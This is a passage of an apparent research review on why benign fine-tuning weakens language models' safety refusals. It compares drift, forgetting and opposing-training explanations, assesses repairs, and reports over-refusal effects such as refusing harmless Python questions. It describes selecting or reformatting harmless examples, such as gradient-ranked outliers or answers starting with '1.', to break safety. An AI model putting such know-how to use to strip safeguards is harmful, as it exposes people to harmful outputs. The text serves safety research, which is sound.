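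An opening that makes a model refuse harmful requests may also make it refuse harmless ones. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found that starting a pretrained model's answer with "I" and "sorry" made it refuse both unsafe requests and safe ones, such as how to stop a Python process. Small details of an opening can also matter, as two forms of "Okay" that differed only in punctuation and spacing led to harmful answers on 42.4% and 0.2% of unsafe requests. *When Safety Routing Breaks* doesn't report how its refusing prefix affected harmless requests, so the prefix result can't show that the model still refused selectively.

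Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, used a more selective method. They took the refusal direction $r$ from the original chat model and edited the weights of one layer in the fine-tuned model. If a weight matrix in that layer produces an output $h$, the edited version produces

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(r^{\top} \Pi h)\, r$$

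where $\Pi$ keeps the part of the output that is most active on harmful requests and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The edit doesn't add a fixed push towards refusal. It amplifies whatever signal the layer still produces along $r$, so it would do nothing if fine-tuning had removed that signal completely.

The edit worked best on a version of Gemma-2-9B that other developers had fine-tuned for finance. Compliance fell from 21% to 0% on 100 general harmful requests and from 71.8% to 7.0% on harmful requests about finance. The repair involved no training on refusals, and these results are reasonable evidence that something useful remained. But the direction came from the original model, so they don't show that the fine-tuned model had kept everything it needed to refuse.

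Chhabra and colleagues examined a medical version of Llama-2-7B-Chat. At the layer they edited, the signal along the refusal direction was roughly a quarter weaker than in the original model, mainly because earlier layers passed on less of it. Harmful and harmless requests were still distinguishable at that layer, though less clearly. However, this model is a poor example of lost refusals because it still refused all 100 general harmful requests before the edit. Its refusals were weak mainly under deliberate attacks and on medical requests.

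### Over-refusal and a second round of fine-tuning

A repaired model with 0% harmful compliance may again be able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may just refuse more. *When Safety Routing Breaks* does not test over-refusal after its repairs. Its tests of general ability usually compare the probabilities of fixed answers, so they would not detect a model that refused every question in conversation. Most of these scores barely changed. The exception was BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, where the fully fine-tuned versions with 10,000 safety examples fell from 66.5% to 55.8% for Llama and from 78.6% to 65.5% for Qwen. Training on refusals might have made the models more likely to answer "no", though the paper does not investigate the drop.

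The task scores in *Safety at One Shot* show that the model does not refuse everything, since it could not then solve maths problems. They are weak evidence of how it treats harmless questions that look dangerous, because the maths and database tasks include none. When Zhang and colleagues restored safety by editing the weights directly, too strong an edit made the model refuse many harmless requests.

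Reteaching a model with stock refusals will probably make it worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that training on refusal statements makes models rely on superficial cues, so that they confuse a question about shooting a good photo with one about shooting a person. Training only on the reasons for refusing reduced these mistakes and kept safety at a similar level. The repairs in *When Safety Routing Breaks* used explicit refusals, the kind of example that caused this confusion.

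The evidence on false refusals is better for the weight edit. Chhabra and colleagues gave each model 1,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions before and after the edit, and the rate of false refusals rose by only 0.2 percentage points on average and by 1.3 at most. Few Alpaca instructions look harmful, though, so this is an easier test than XSTest or OR-Bench.

None of these papers fine-tunes a repaired model on harmless data a second time. The closest evidence is from *When Safety Routing Breaks*, where 256 extra safety examples did not help the original models withstand full fine-tuning on harmless data. A repair with 10 or 50 similar examples seems unlikely to last longer. But that experiment tested only the first round of damage, and the network in *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* forgot less each time it relearned a task, until new training barely affected its performance on the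 first task. If refusals behave the same way, several cycles of loss and repair might protect them better than one.

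## How the loss grows with the amount of training

If fine-tuning weakens refusals by moving the weights, moving them further should weaken refusals more, so more steps, higher learning rates and more passes through the data should all make the model comply with more harmful requests. Some experiments show this pattern. In others, most of the safety loss occurs within a few dozen steps, and in a few, the model becomes safer again as training continues.

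### The curve that drift predicts

If the safety loss grows with the square of the distance the weights move, and they move at a steady speed, the first half of training would do only a quarter of the damage. On the curvature account of Springer and colleagues, the first half would do a sixteenth. They suggest that this steep curve explains safety failures that seem sudden.

The weights move more slowly as training continues, because the gradient shrinks as the model learns the user's task. In the toy example with one weight and a learning rate of 0.01, the weight gets halfway to the user's optimum after 69 steps, when the safety loss is 12.5, and three quarters of the way after 138 steps, when the loss is 28. The loss eventually approaches 50. So even simple drift would make the safety loss rise slowly at first, then steeply, and then level off.

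Counting each answer as either a refusal or compliance makes the curve look more abrupt. In an invented example, a model's margin for refusing over complying follows a bell curve across harmful requests, with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. Fine-tuning lowers every margin by the same amount, and the model complies with a request once its margin falls below zero.

| Margin lost | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
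|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 0.1% | 2% | 16% | 50% | 84% | 98% |

The margin falls by the same amount each time, but compliance barely changes at first, then jumps by 34 points, then levels off near 100%. A sudden rise in compliance is therefore weak evidence of a sudden internal change. The margins could still be falling after compliance levels off near the maximum, but a plateau far below the maximum suggests that they have stopped.

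### From 100 examples to 5,000

*When Safety Routing Breaks* varied the number of Alpaca examples from 100 to 5,000, with five passes through the data each time. It tested full fine-tuning, LoRA and adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM), which updates every weight but favours flat regions of the loss. The table gives results for the two original models, averaged over two random seeds. Before fine-tuning, Llama complied with 6.2% of harmful requests and scored 68.6 on MMLU, and Qwen complied with 7.3% and scored 74.3.

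| Model and method | Compliance, 100 examples | Compliance, 5,000 examples | MMLU, 100 examples | MMLU, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, full | 75.4% | 71.2% | 55.0 | 28.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ASAM | 63.3% | 68.5% | 59.6 | 35.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.2 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full | 63.6% | 57.9% | 69.7 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ASAM | 32.7% | 60.3% | 73.3 | 61.9 |
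| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.2 | 71.7 |

The LoRA results fit drift well. Compliance rose with the amount of data in both models and in all four versions with extra safety training. Under full fine-tuning, increasing the data from 100 to 5,000 examples made almost no difference. Compliance was lower with the larger amount in five of the six versions, and it rose only from 67.0% to 67.9% in the sixth, the model that had learned to refuse through DPO.

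The plateau at around 70% could be the highest rate that removing safety training can produce. Even pretrained models with no safety training don't give a harmful answer to every request, and 25 steps may have been enough to remove most of what safety training added. Damage to the model's general ability could also limit the rate. After 5,000 examples, Llama was close to guessing on MMLU, and a model in that state may try to comply but produce nothing that a judge would count as harmful. Simple drift can explain the full fine-tuning results only if one of these limits also applies.

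### One stage or two?

*When Safety Routing Breaks* divides the damage into two stages. With little data, fine-tuning disrupts the late step that turns recognition of harm into a refusal, but general ability mostly survives. With much more data, the accumulated changes cause catastrophic forgetting, and MMLU scores fall along with safety. LoRA and ASAM would help in the first stage by limiting sharp changes near the output, but they would not prevent the second.

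The timing of the general damage fits this poorly for Llama, which had already lost almost a third of its margin above random guessing on MMLU after 100 examples. It fits better for Qwen, which had lost only about a tenth of its margin after 100 examples and about half after 5,000.

Refusals and general knowledge don't decline together in the later stage, which is a bigger difficulty for the forgetting explanation. Between 100 and 5,000 examples, full fine-tuning cut Llama's MMLU score by 27 points while compliance fell slightly. Over the same range, LoRA cut MMLU by only 3 points while compliance rose by 42 points. If general forgetting drove the later loss of refusals, the LoRA model should have lost much more general knowledge.

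A single process running at different speeds would explain both results more simply. Full fine-tuning would already have reached the plateau after 100 examples, while LoRA would still be at the flat beginning of the curve. This is plausible because 100 examples gave full fine-tuning about 25 steps and LoRA about 20. LoRA's learning rate was four times as high, but the two rates aren't comparable, since LoRA applies its rate to two thin matrices whose product starts at zero. After 20 steps, the LoRA model may have learned little of anything, including the Alpaca task. Knowing the training loss and how far the weights moved would settle the question, but the paper doesn't report them.

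Cao and colleagues trained models with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, in both cases for 200 steps on the same 1,600 examples. Averaged over three instruction datasets and three seeds, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 44% of harmful requests after LoRA training and 76% after full fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B complied with 27% and 52%, respectively. LoRA still did less damage, but the gap was far smaller than at 100 examples, where the rates were 2.4% and 75.4%. LoRA's near-complete protection at 100 examples therefore seems to have come partly from ending training so early.

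### Learning rates, batch sizes and repeated passes

Qi and colleagues (2023) suspected that higher learning rates and smaller batches harmed safety more because larger, less stable updates move the model further from its alignment.

However, the batch-size comparison doesn't separate the effect of noisier steps from the effect of more steps. In a single pass through the data, batches of 16 give eight times as many steps as batches of 128, so the weights have more chances to drift. The drift explanation therefore predicts more damage from smaller batches even if noise has no effect, and the result can't show that noise caused the damage.

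Repeated passes over the same data give less consistent results. According to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Qi and colleagues found that harmfulness fell slightly between one and five epochs, while Lyu and colleagues (2024) found that it generally rose with more epochs. The paper adds that most experiments use a single run with fixed settings, which makes such differences hard to interpret. In the LoRA runs by Cao and colleagues, three copies of Llama trained on Alpaca with identical settings except the random seed complied with 34%, 47% and 59% of harmful requests.

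Qi and colleagues suggested that overfitting makes the model worse at writing harmful answers, which would hide further damage to its refusals. Kim and colleagues found that the effect of extra epochs depends on the learning rate. At a high rate, compliance with harmful requests rose early and stayed high. At a lower rate, further epochs reduced it from 15.56% to 8.56%, while task performance stayed the same or improved slightly. This is evidence against the idea that every additional step does more harm, and it fits their view that gentle training can keep the weights inside the safety basin.

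### Can gentler training avoid the loss?

Kim and colleagues looked for training settings that would preserve refusals when they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly. They varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of gradient accumulation steps. They also trained for more epochs with the gentler settings, so that low compliance with harmful requests would not just reflect less learning.

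They then tried averaging the weights during training. At each step $t$, the method mixes the running average with the current weights $\theta_t$:

$$\bar\theta_t = \eta\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t$$

| Training on Dolly | Compliance, by phrase matching | GPT-4o harmfulness score (1 to 5) | MT-Bench (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary settings | 15.96% | 1.594 | 4.46 |
| Best settings | 4.62% | 1.338 | 4.89 |
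| Weight averaging | 2.70% | 1.024 | 4.33 |

The size of the improvement depends on the judge. Better settings removed 71% of the harmful compliance as measured by phrase matching, but the GPT-4o score moved only 43% of the way back to its minimum of 1. Gentler training probably preserves more of the chat model's usual phrasing, including phrases that the list counts as refusals. Weight averaging did well by both measures.

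It is also unclear whether the safer models learned as much from Dolly. MT-Bench tests general instruction-following, which the chat model could do before fine-tuning, so a model that barely changed could score well without having learned much from Dolly. The loss on held-out Dolly examples would be a better check. On Alpaca, the best settings lowered compliance from 18.46% to 8.08%, but the MT-Bench score also fell from 4.98 to 4.67.

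Other tests also show a drawback. On WildJailbreak, the best settings for Dolly lowered the model's score on harmless prompts from 80.5 to 74.8, while compliance with harmful prompts fell only from 57.5% to 48.9%. Qwen and Phi models showed similar declines on the harmless prompts. Gentler training may have preserved unnecessary refusals along with useful ones, much as logit distillation did for Llama-3-8B.

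Heavier averaging, with $\eta = 0.4$, reduced compliance to zero but also lowered the MT-Bench score to 3.29. Kim and colleagues attribute the safety benefit to the average retaining the influence of the original weights. The printed formula can't have this effect, because with $\eta = 0.25$ and an update at every step, the original weights' share of the average is about one in a million after ten steps. Either the procedure they ran differs from the formula, or something else protected the model.

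The distance measurements broadly support drift. Fine-tuned models whose weights had moved further from the original showed higher compliance. Adding random noise to the weights also removed refusals before it did much harm to general performance. This is compatible with the argument that random changes miss the sensitive directions, because the noise was very large. A random change of 0.004 to each of seven billion weights adds up to a distance of more than 300, so even the tiny fraction that falls along sensitive directions can matter.

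The distance the weights move is, on its own, a poor predictor of how much safety is lost, though. When Kim and colleagues penalised movement equally in all directions, compliance fell only from 15.96% to 14.42% after training on Dolly, and it did not fall at all on Alpaca. MT-Bench scores dropped by more than half a point in both cases. As with the digit networks that Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained, a uniform penalty seems to hinder learning of the new task without protecting the weights that matter most for the old one.

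LoRA and gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update, also helped in this setting. Compliance on AdvBench was 3.72% with LoRA and 9.62% with clipping, compared with 15.96% for ordinary full fine-tuning. In the 2023 study, LoRA, run with a higher learning rate and smaller batches, did more damage than full fine-tuning. So the way LoRA is run seems to matter at least as much as the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

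### How early the damage comes

The checkpoints that Cao and colleagues saved during 40 LoRA runs show the timing in more detail. The table gives medians for the 22 runs that ended with weakened refusals. The learning rate rose briefly and then declined along a cosine curve, so the later steps were smaller. The second column shows how much of the run's total learning rate the model had used by each checkpoint.

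| Step | Share of total learning rate used | Retention at the template's last token | Rise in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 21% | 0.50 | 9 points |
| 50 | 45% | 0.46 | 18 points |
| 100 | 81% | 0.46 | 20 points |
| 200 | 100% | 0.45 | 22 points |

Harmful compliance lagged behind the harmfulness signal at the template's last token, and a threshold accounts for part of this lag. If compliance starts at 2% and the margins follow a bell curve, a rise of 9 points requires about 60% of the shift needed for a rise of 22 points. The rest of the lag could mean that the signal at this token and the decision to refuse change at different rates.

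The later flattening is harder to explain by a threshold or a ceiling, because these models still refused most harmful requests and compliance had room to rise. Smaller steps late in training explain only some of it. Compliance rose by just 4 points over the last 55% of the cumulative learning rate, so the margins must have nearly stopped falling.

Drift towards a fixed destination would produce this pattern, as in the toy example. The model may quickly learn how answers in the new dataset begin, after which the gradient no longer changes how its refusals begin. This is consistent with the 2024 experiments by Qi and colleagues, where most of the damage from training on dialogue summaries came within the first ten steps. Opposing training could produce the same pattern if the data quickly teach the model to answer every request directly.

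The early damage is hard to reconcile with the slow start that Springer and colleagues predict. When 21% of the total learning rate had been used, about 0.2% of the final damage would have occurred if damage grew with the fourth power of training time, and about 5% if it grew with the square. These figures describe the loss on refusals, so they don't translate directly into compliance. But if the fourth-power law applied to these runs at all, it probably applied only before the first checkpoint.

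The averages also combine runs that behaved differently. In 10 of the 22 runs, the signal was within 0.1 of its final value by step 25. In others, including every Qwen3-32B run that weakened refusals, it kept falling for longer, which looks more like gradual drift.

The other 18 runs count against the simplest version of the drift explanation. They used the same number of steps and the same learning rates, but the median rise in compliance was zero at every checkpoint. Their hidden states also moved. Across all the fine-tuned models that kept their refusals, the states at the template's last token moved by a median of 0.84 times the distance between harmful and harmless requests. Whether the movement damages refusals must therefore depend heavily on its direction, and hence on the data.

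### Training on one task after another

Developers sometimes fine-tune a model several times. If drift causes the safety loss, the damage should build up with each round. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado ran plain fine-tuning on their three tasks (code, news summaries and science questions) in all six possible orders. The table gives harmful compliance after each task. Before fine-tuning, the rate was 5.8% for Llama-3-8B and 52.1% for Mistral-7B.

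| Order of tasks | Llama-3-8B after tasks 1, 2 and 3 | Mistral-7B after tasks 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, science | 30.4%, 30.4%, 43.3% | 59.2%, 72.5%, 76.2% |
| Science, summaries, code | 10.4%, 22.1%, 19.6% | 65.4%, 72.9%, 57.9% |
| Summaries, code, science | 28.7%, 30.4%, 52.1% | 68.3%, 66.2%, 74.6% |
| Code, science, summaries | 30.4%, 34.6%, 33.8% | 59.2%, 75.0%, 73.8% |
| Summaries, science, code | 28.7%, 38.8%, 24.6% | 68.3%, 75.8%, 67.1% |
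| Science, code, summaries | 10.4%, 22.1%, 27.9% | 65.4%, 62.5%, 62.5% |

Compliance ended above its starting rate in all twelve sequences, but the average increase was largest with the first task, although each task added the same amount of training. Averaged over the six orders, Llama's compliance rose by 17 points with the first task, 7 with the second and 4 with the third. Mistral's rose by 12 points, then by 6 or 7, then fell by 2.

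The effect of the science questions on Llama seems to depend strongly on when the model learned them. Compliance after the science training was 10.4% when that training came first and averaged 47.7% when it came last. Much of that gap came from the earlier tasks, which had already raised compliance to 30.4% in both orders that ended with science. The science questions themselves added 4.6 points when they came first, and 12.9 and 21.7 points when they came last.

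A threshold could explain much of even this smaller difference. If requests' distances from the point where the model complies are normally distributed, going from 5.8% to 10.4% takes a shift of 0.31 standard deviations, and going from 30.4% to 43.3% takes 0.34. A shift of the same size raises the percentage more when more requests are close to that point. In the other order, the rise to 52.1% takes a shift of 0.57, so the threshold alone doesn't explain it. The earlier tasks may have changed the weights in a way that made the science data more harmful. Mistral doesn't share the pattern, since the science questions added 13.3 points when they came first and only 3.7 and 8.4 when they came last.

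Splitting the same amount of training into separate rounds made little difference for Llama. Its compliance rose by 22.9 points after three successive rounds on parts of the code data, 5,000 examples in total, and by 24.6 points after a single round on the same number of code examples. Mistral's compliance rose by 17.5 points after three rounds and 7.1 points after one, so repeated rounds may do extra harm in some models.

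The falls in compliance are the clearest evidence against steady accumulation. In one sequence, training on code lowered Mistral's compliance from 72.9% to 57.9%, undoing about 70% of the earlier rise. Code training lowered compliance in six of the eight cases where it followed another task. Random seeds probably don't explain a 15-point fall, because final compliance had a standard deviation of only one to three points across seeds in the task order that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated.

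Compliance may have fallen because the model became worse at writing answers that the judge would count as harmful, rather than because its old refusals came back. If code training had restored the model's earlier caution, it should also have brought back more unnecessary refusals, but plain fine-tuning removed most of Mistral's unnecessary refusals on OR-Bench, with little variation between the six orders.

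Wang and colleagues observed a recovery that is harder to dismiss in this way. With some harmless data, harmful compliance in a small Llama model rose early in training, then fell most of the way back by step 300. Their measure counts refusal phrases, so the model must have started using them again, even though its weights were still changing and nobody had added refusals to the data. Steady drift away from refusal can't explain this, but overwriting could still have caused the initial loss. The weights may have moved back along the few directions that matter for refusal while they kept moving along others.

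## Why equal amounts of different harmless data do unequal damage

The same amount of fine-tuning can remove many of a model's refusals or none of them, depending on the data. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned seven chat models on each dataset with three random seeds, for 21 runs per dataset. Every run used 1,600 examples and 200 LoRA steps with the same settings. Alpaca raised harmful compliance by at least 10 points in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18, and the programming instructions of Code-Alpaca in 15. The median rises were 22, 22 and 15 points, respectively. Training on school maths (GSM8K) or medical exam questions (MedQA) usually changed compliance by only a few points. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, where GSM8K raised it by 23 to 35 points.

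The table shows harmful compliance for four of the models, averaged over the three seeds.

| Model | Before | Alpaca | Dolly | Code-Alpaca | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 46.9% | 45.2% | 38.9% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 25.6% | 28.3% | 28.4% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 65.7% | 49.5% | 82.5% | 23.7% | 24.4% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 23.0% | 38.2% | 9.0% | 28.4% | 0.3% |

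Small differences in damage between datasets may be noise, since runs that differed only in their random seed ended a median of 5 points apart, and in one case 26 points apart. But noise can't explain why Llama complied with almost half of the harmful requests after fine-tuning on Alpaca and almost none after fine-tuning on GSM8K. The ranking of the datasets also depends on the model. Code-Alpaca did the most damage to Ministral, but it did much less damage to OLMo than Alpaca or Dolly did.

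Every question in GSM8K and MedQA has an answer, and neither dataset contains refusals, yet most models still refused harmful requests after training on them. Neither the absence of refusals in the training data nor a large number of helpful answers is therefore enough to weaken refusals. The simplest versions of the forgetting and opposing-training explanations don't account for this result, and both need to explain what makes Alpaca different.

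### Which examples do the most damage

*What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) looked for differences within a single dataset. It ranked harmless examples by gradient, placing those highest whose gradients resembled those of openly harmful examples and differed from those of refusals. It then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had complied with no harmful requests before fine-tuning, on the top 100 examples, the bottom 100 or 100 chosen at random. The table gives the share of answers that a GPT-3.5 judge scored as fully harmful, averaged over five seeds.

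| Source of the 100 examples | Top of the ranking | Random | Bottom of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 66.5% | 13.0% | 3.8% |
| Dolly | 53.3% | 8.2% | 17.5% |
| GSM8K | 53.4% | 41.0% | 19.4% |

The 100 top-ranked Alpaca examples did as much damage as 100 openly harmful ones (65.8%), and more than a single pass through all of Alpaca did (34.6%). The ranking worked less well on Dolly, where the bottom-ranked examples seemed to do more harm than random ones, though the results varied widely between seeds.

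Resemblance to harmful data predicted damage poorly on its own. When He and colleagues left refusals out of the ranking, the lowest-ranked Alpaca examples did slightly more damage than the highest-ranked ones (53.1% against 46.6%). The resemblances were also very weak. On a scale from −1 to 1, gradient similarity to the harmful data was 0.05 for list-style examples, 0.01 for GSM8K, and about −0.04 for random examples. A small step on the random examples should therefore have made harmful answers slightly less likely, so gradients at the starting weights can't explain why training on those examples raised harmful compliance from zero to 13.0%.

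Many of the top-ranked examples were lists or maths questions. To test the effect of format, He and colleagues rewrote the answers in 100 random examples as lists, sometimes just by putting "1." at the start. The requests stayed the same and the answers changed mainly in form, but harmful compliance after training rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of a response, since a model that has learned to begin with "1." may no longer begin with "I'm sorry".

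Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, found damaging examples without comparing them to harmful ones. They scored each example by how much one training step on it would lower its own loss. For a step of size $\eta$ and a gradient $g_i$, that is approximately

$$\eta\, g_i^{\top} g_i = \eta\, \lVert g_i \rVert^2$$

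Examples that are unusual for the model tend to score highly. More than 90% of the top examples had very short answers, and models trained on them gave harmful answers that were too brief to be very useful. Guan and colleagues then corrected the score for length and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the new top 100. The model's average harmfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 1.18 to 3.47 with Alpaca examples and 3.71 with Dolly examples. With random examples, it stayed near 1.18, at 1.13 for Alpaca and 1.21 for Dolly.

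The score rises with the squared length of the gradient, so it favours examples with large gradients. Training on a hundred of these may move the weights further than training on a hundred random examples, in which case simple drift would explain part of the damage. But common optimisers rescale large gradients, so we would need to know how far the weights moved to say how much of the damage drift explains.

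### Instructions and tasks

Cao and colleagues chose their datasets with an earlier distinction in mind. In *Do as I do (Safely)*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) separated open-ended instruction data, such as Alpaca, from task data with a known right answer. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on seven task datasets, including GSM8K, true-or-false questions and sentence completion. In their usual formats, these datasets rarely made the model more harmful, but deliberately changing how the same harmless questions were presented could make it much more harmful.

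Format also affected how well safety examples protected the model against such manipulated data. Examples that imitated the style of the user's data kept harmful compliance below 1% on one test set, compared with 5% to 84% for the other approaches tested. Eiras and colleagues suggest that instruction data make a model forget part of its safety training in favour of being helpful, which combines the two causes that Qi and colleagues had proposed separately.

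### Similarity to the original safety data

The damage may also depend on how closely the user's data resemble the data that taught the model to refuse. To test this, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, aligned pretrained Llama-2 models themselves, using 52,000 ordinary dialogues mixed with 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples. They chose the safety examples most similar to the user's data, the least similar, or a random selection, and measured similarity on the model's hidden states. The table gives harmful compliance after fine-tuning on the user's data, in the order most similar, random, least similar.

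| Model and number of safety examples | After Alpaca | After dialogue summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, 5,000 | 44.7%, 41.3%, 39.7% | 39.0%, 36.7%, 35.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, 1,000 | 48.3%, 56.3%, 45.3% | 55.0%, 48.7%, 47.7% |
| Llama-2-13B, 5,000 | 52.8%, 53.3%, 48.7% | 80.3%, 76.3%, 70.0% |
| Llama-2-13B, 1,000 | 56.0%, 59.3%, 50.3% | 85.7%, 80.0%, 77.0% |

The least similar safety data gave the best result in all eight comparisons, by 3 to 10 points over the most similar. But results did not improve steadily as similarity decreased. With Alpaca, random selection did worse than the most similar data in three of the four cases. Some of the gap also existed before fine-tuning. The 13B models with 5,000 safety examples started at about 16.7% with the most similar data and 10.3% with the least similar, and this initial gap could account for more than half of the 10-point difference after fine-tuning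 on the summaries.

Similarity therefore seems to have a modest effect, much smaller than the gap between Alpaca and GSM8K in the released Llama model. This effect is also weak evidence for forgetting, because forgetting could have explained the opposite result equally well. Training on similar data might overwrite the weights that refusals use, or it might keep those weights in use and so preserve them.

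### Does the damage require conflict with safety?

If conflict with safety were the main cause, training on the least conflicting examples should leave refusals mostly intact. *When Safety Routing Breaks* tests this by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on the 100 lowest-ranked Alpaca examples in each of two rankings, one based on He and colleagues' method and the other on Guan and colleagues'.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | 100 random examples | Bottom 100, He's method | Bottom 100, Guan's method |
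|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| With 256 extra refusal examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| With 10,000 extra refusal examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

The model complied with 6.2% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, so choosing the least conflicting examples by He's method prevented about a third of the rise in compliance. Conflict affects how severe the damage is, but the model lost many of its refusals even when fine-tuned on the least conflicting examples. Guan's method gave less consistent results and in one case did worse than random selection. Its score measures how unusual an example is, not whether the example conflicts with refusal, which makes these results less surprising.

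The test is limited because the bottom examples may still conflict with safety, though less than the rest of Alpaca does, and because the ranking uses gradients from before training, which change as the weights move. The training was also harsh for Llama-3.1-8B. With the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes, He and colleagues saw only 3.8% compliance after training Llama-2-7B-Chat on the bottom Alpaca examples. In Llama-3.1-8B, 100 random examples were enough to cut general knowledge sharply, so some of the 52.7% may come from broad damage to the model, which would count as forgetting or poor optimisation, not as training that opposes safety.

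### Harmless requests that the model would have refused

The best support for the opposing-training explanation comes from Wang and colleagues, who trace the damage to harmless requests that the aligned model would have refused before fine-tuning. Their most informative comparison used four sets of 100 harmless examples. All four had the same answers, came from the same original examples and were used for the same amount of training. They differed only in how the requests were worded, and so in how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused them before fine-tuning.

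As the initial refusal rate rose from 6% to 18%, 49% and 88%, average harmfulness after training rose from 1.07 to 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03 on a scale from 1 to 5. In the control, training on the same answers with the original requests gave a score of 1.00, compared with 1.01 before any fine-tuning. The answers, the number of examples and the number of steps therefore can't have caused the difference, although the comparison rests on one random seed.

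In a related run, the model's refusal rate on 200 ordinary instructions rose only from 3.0% to 3.5%, so it did not simply stop refusing or lose its general ability to respond. Training on harmless requests that the model had been refusing probably taught it to refuse less, including when requests were harmful.

Forgetting remains a possible explanation, because the four sets may have moved the weights by different distances. A model inclined to refuse gives the target answer a low probability, so the loss starts higher and training has more to change. Wang and colleagues did compare the direction of the weight changes. In the part of the weights they examined, the change from their damaging data had a similarity of 0.62 to the change from ordinary data. In the 5% of entries where those two changes differed most, the damaging data's change resembled the changes from two openly harmful datasets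 slightly more than the ordinary data's change did (0.13 against 0.04, and 0.23 against 0.20). These gaps are small, and the entries were chosen for their differences, so the result only weakly suggests that the damaging data shares a direction with harmful training.

The explanation also leaves most of the original problem unsolved. Ordinary Alpaca data did little harm in these experiments, but in the LoRA runs by Cao and colleagues, 1,600 Alpaca examples raised the same Llama model's harmful compliance to 47%. Chat models rarely refuse requests like those in Alpaca, so something else must have caused most of that rise.

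### Can forgetting explain unequal damage?

A supporter of the forgetting explanation can reply that interference always depends on how two tasks overlap, as the second-order estimate implies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the safety loss has a curvature of 100 along a few sensitive directions and 1 everywhere else, and that two datasets each move the weights a distance of 1. If 10% of the squared distance for one dataset lies along the sensitive directions, the safety loss rises by $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.1 \times 100 + 0.9 \times 1)$, or about 5.5. If only 1% does for the other, it rises by about 1.0. Two datasets that move the weights equally far can therefore damage safety by very different amounts, even if neither teaches anything about refusing.

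The reply is sound, so unequal damage does not refute the forgetting explanation. But the ranking of datasets by damage does not support it either, because the explanation can fit any ranking after the fact. The ranking would be evidence for forgetting only if it were predicted in advance, for example from the sensitive directions of the aligned model and a short trial run on each dataset.

Researchers could also compare datasets after training has moved the weights equally far, instead of after an equal number of examples. If Alpaca and GSM8K then did similar damage, the difference between them would mostly come from how far each moves the weights. Hidden-state measurements suggest that the amount of change plays some part. In the runs by Cao and colleagues, the hidden states at the end of a request typically moved about 1.7 times as far in models whose refusals weakened as in models that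 kept refusing, even though the number of training steps was the same.

Another option is to stop training once each dataset has taught the model an equal amount of its task. The GSM8K subsets chosen by He and colleagues come close to this. Llama-2-7B-Chat started at 18.4% accuracy. Training on the top examples raised accuracy to 21.0% and harmful compliance to 53.4%, while training on the bottom ones raised them to 19.2% and 19.4%. Since the model learned almost equal amounts from both subsets, most of the damage was not necessary for learning maths. However, the accuracy gains were so small that neither subset taught the model much.

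Neither comparison would fully separate forgetting from opposing training, since both allow the direction of movement to matter. A more direct test would be to subtract the weight change $\Delta$ from the aligned model as well as adding it. By the second-order estimate, the two rises in safety loss are

$$R_{+} \approx g^{\top}\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top}H\Delta, \qquad R_{-} \approx -g^{\top}\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top}H\Delta$$

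If fine-tuning weakens refusal only because it moves the weights away from a good position, subtracting the weight change $\Delta$ from the original weights should raise the loss on refusals about as much as adding it does. If the data push against refusal, subtracting $\Delta$ should do less harm or even make the model refuse more. Half the difference between the two rises in loss estimates the push, $g^{\top}\Delta$, and half their sum estimates the damage from curvature. These estimates hold only for small changes, so the test would need an early checkpoint or a scaled-down $\Delta$.

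### Why school maths is harmless in some models and not in others

The effect of GSM8K is harder to explain because it varies so much between studies. In *Unforgotten Safety*, fine-tuning on 5,000 GSM8K problems brought harmful compliance to 66.0% in Llama-2-7B. Cao and colleagues saw almost no effect in six of their seven models, and Eiras and colleagues found GSM8K mostly harmless too.

The most likely explanation is the starting model. *Unforgotten Safety* aligns a pretrained model using only its 10,000 safety examples, with no general instruction tuning. The model therefore learns to respond to requests almost entirely from this small dataset, and the maths examples may replace much of what it learned. Released chat models have had far more varied post-training and can usually already solve maths problems in a conversation, so fine-tuning on GSM8K may change their general responses less.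 The models of Maini and colleagues also learned to refuse in a research setting, and those pretrained on ordinary web text reached 38.8% after GSM8K.

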